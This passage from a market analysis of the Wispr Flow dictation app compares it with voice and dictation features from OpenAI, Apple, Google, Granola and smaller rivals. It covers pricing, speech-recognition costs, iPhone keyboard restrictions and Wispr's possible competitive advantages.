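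The feature comes with ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business, Edu and Enterprise plans but not the free one, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT Voice can now supercharge your desktop tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Using voice* distinguishes it from the app's plain dictation, which only turns speech into a prompt for the user to send. On a Mac, a user can turn on screen sharing and say "Take a look at this" about the window in front. OpenAI is already selling a basic version of the ability Rastrow's latency example needs, which is working out what a speaker means by "this".

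OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agrees with Kraning about where computing is going. According to Forlini, Brockman told reporters on the day of the launch that clicking and typing were "a phase" people would want to leave behind within a couple of years. OpenAI wants the voice business for itself, so the more accurate Kraning's forecast is, the more competition Wispr should expect.

Apple and Google are building assistants for the same purpose. Apple's new Siri can draft an email, edit and share a set of photos, and use what is on the screen. Apple planned to release it as a test version in English, but not in China or, at first, on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. On Pixel phones, Gemini can carry out multi-step tasks in more than 40 apps, according to Google's *7 can’t-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch*.

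Microsoft offers dictation in Windows and voice conversations with Copilot. Garfinkle also names Anthropic among the companies working on dictation and voice, but doesn't describe a product.

These assistants threaten Wispr's plans more than its present business. Someone who tells an agent to deal with an email may never dictate a reply, but people who want to choose the words still need dictation.

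### Smaller apps and cheaper speech recognition

The journalist Ivan Mehta showed how many smaller competitors there are by linking each word of a 20-word sentence to a different voice product. His article, *Granola and Wispr are fighting for your Fn key* (2026), argues that such apps are easy to build with AI-written code but difficult to scale.

Makers of rival dictation apps compete mainly on price and privacy. Aqua Voice charges about a third less than Wispr. Superwhisper can run entirely on the user's laptop or phone, and in July it added a speech recognition model from Cohere that anyone can download. Mehta reports that Willow and Fireflies, a meeting-notes company, are moving toward making basic dictation free. Makers of other software are adding dictation as an extra. For example, Raycast, a productivity app, now lets people dictate notes and speak prompts to an AI model.

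| Product | Price | Free use or main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flow Pro | $15 a month, or $144 a year | Free plan has 2,000 words a week on computers and 1,000 on phones |
| Aqua Voice Pro | $10 a month, or $96 a year | Free plan has 1,000 words in total |
| Granola's dictation | Free | Unlimited words |
| BetterWispr | Free | Mac only |
| Apple's new dictation | Included with the device | Recent models with enough memory |
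| Google's Rambler | Included with the phone | Simpler version after an unspecified limit |
| ChatGPT Voice on the desktop | Included in paid plans | Not on the free plan |

A new company can rent a speech recognizer cheaply instead of building its own. On 3 September Microsoft began offering MAI-Transcribe-2 to developers for $0.10 per hour of audio, and Aqua sells access to its model for $0.39 per hour. For a subscriber who dictates for an hour on each of 250 working days, recognition would cost $25 a year at Microsoft's rate and about $98 at Aqua's. Wispr charges $144 for a year of Flow.

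Most subscribers dictate far less than that, so the actual cost per person is probably a few dollars. Microsoft's rate is a special offer that expires at the end of the year, and neither rate includes the language model that cleans up the text. Even so, recognition is cheap enough that owning Canto gives Wispr an advantage only if it is noticeably better than the models competitors can rent.

Competition is also spreading to the business market, where Wispr hopes to grow. Superwhisper once got 80 to 90% of its revenue from individuals. By July, business plans brought in 40%, McLauchlan reported in *Superwhisper partners with Cohere for all-Canadian voice-to-text AI* (2026). The company was also planning to expand its meeting feature.

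### Granola and the Fn key

When Wispr launched Notetaker in August, it began competing with Granola, which was known for meeting notes. Granola responded on 29 October with free dictation that works in any app and has no word limit.

Granola's dictation used the Fn key, which also starts Flow on a Mac, so people who had both apps saw everything they said appear twice. Wispr emailed its users step-by-step instructions for turning off Granola's dictation.

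The advice was useful to anyone whose dictated text appeared twice, though giving one of the apps a different key would also have fixed the problem. But Wispr's customers also learned from the email that some of them already had a free alternative on their computers. One of them, Sumanth Puram, posted on X about learning of the feature from the email. Puram then turned it on and canceled Flow. When Mehta reproduced the post, it had about 82,500 views and nearly 1,400 likes.

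Puram's post shows that a paying customer can leave Flow within minutes, and that their saved words and settings may not be enough to keep them. It doesn't show how many people did the same. People who followed the instructions and kept using Flow had less reason to post about it, and many of the likes were probably for the joke. Puram also posted too early to know whether Granola's dictation was as good. A better test would compare cancellations before and after 29 October among people who had both apps, but only Wispr has those records.

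The day after Granola's release, Wispr announced that people had dictated 100 billion words with Flow. The total had passed 60 billion by 17 August, so the next 40 billion took about 11 weeks, or roughly 3.8 billion a week. If growth had been steady up to August, people would have been dictating about 3.4 billion words a week by then. They were probably still dictating more each month, but growth seems to have slowed before Granola's release.

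Granola can afford to give dictation away because it charges for its notes, and free dictation can pay for itself by attracting customers for them. In July its Business plan cost $14 per user per month and its Enterprise plan cost at least $35. Someone who pays $14 for Granola and $12 for Flow can now save the $12 by using Granola for dictation.

Wispr could try the same thing in reverse by using Notetaker to keep people subscribed to Flow. But meeting notes are at least as crowded a market as dictation. Wispr would compete with Granola, Fireflies and Read AI, and Carey points out that Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet have their own notetaking. Microsoft is also giving Teams administrators a way to block outside AI bots from meetings automatically. This shouldn't affect apps like Granola that record without sending a bot into the meeting, but it shows how much control a platform's owner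 has.

### Who controls the keyboard and the microphone

Wispr is most vulnerable on the iPhone. Apple's own keyboard has dictation built in, but Apple doesn't let other companies' keyboards record sound, even if the user grants them "Full Access". *Potentially Unfair Limitation for Third-Party Keyboard Developers*, a developer's post on Apple's forum, argues that this is inconsistent because a keyboard with Full Access can already send what people type over the internet. The post suggests that the rule may conflict with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how large platforms favor their own products.

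Flow gets around the rule by switching to the main Flow app, which starts the recording, and then returning the user to the app they were in. Apple's iOS 26.4 update interfered with the return. The April version of Wispr's *Adapting to iOS 26.4* (2026) told users that they might have to swipe back by hand. Flow could also no longer change its writing style to suit each app. Wispr wrote that it couldn't override the switching behavior. Superwhisper lost the automatic return too.

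By 13 November Wispr had restored part of what it had lost. According to the updated page, Flow automatically sends people back when it can identify where they came from and recording has started. But most users apparently still have one default style for every app. Flow on Mac, Windows and Android was unaffected.

An app can avoid some of the switching by keeping the microphone on in the background between dictations, as Flow's background feature does. *Custom keyboard*, a post on the same forum, objects that this makes users choose between convenience and the iPhone's microphone protections. Apple may have had good security reasons for its rules, but the rules make its competitors' products clumsier and worse for privacy.

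Flow also takes more effort to set up than Apple's dictation, which the owner of a recent iPhone can use without installing anything. A new Flow user on iPhone has to install the app, add its keyboard, allow Full Access and give permission to use the microphone. Even then, the phone switches to another keyboard in fields for numbers and email addresses.

### Wispr's possible advantages

Wispr's best protection against competitors is that Flow works on Mac, Windows, iPhone and Android. Someone with a Windows computer at work and an iPhone can use the same Flow dictionary on both. Apple has little reason to bring its dictation to Windows. Google comes closest to matching Flow's range, with Rambler on Android, Eloquent on the iPhone and Gemini on the Mac, but those are three separate products.

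Flow also works with different companies' AI models. ChatGPT Voice directs OpenAI's agents, while Flow can put a spoken request into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This is valuable to programmers who switch between models, but it will matter less if every AI app gets good dictation of its own.

Personal vocabulary is a weaker advantage. A long list of saved names makes switching to another app inconvenient, but most people could retype the names they use every day in a few minutes. Rambler also starts with the words people have already saved in Gboard.

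The value of Wispr's usage data is harder to judge. Rosenthal and colleagues call users' corrections a "moat", and Canto-2's rapid improvement on difficult names fits that claim, although Wispr also scaled up the model. Google could also learn from corrections, because people fix Rambler's mistakes in Google's own keyboard. Apple probably learns less from them, since its dictation runs on the device.

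These advantages matter little to someone who rarely dictates, but a small difference in accuracy can justify the price for someone who dictates all day. If Flow made one fewer mistake per 100 words than a phone's free dictation, and each mistake took six seconds to fix, it would save six seconds per 100 words. An annual subscription costs about $2.77 a week.

| Words dictated per week | Time saved per week | Cost per hour saved |
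|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.5 minutes | $66 |
| 4,000 | 4 minutes | $42 |
| 10,000 | 10 minutes | $17 |

Many employers would pay $17 to save an hour of a skilled worker's time, but few students would pay $66 to save an hour of their own. If free dictation improves until the difference is one mistake in 200 words, every cost in the last column doubles.

Anderson (2026), in *Wispr Flow Has Transformed Modern Communication*, called Flow the best dictation tool on the market despite many new competitors. The review appeared on 18 June, before Apple released its new dictation to the public and before Granola made its dictation free.
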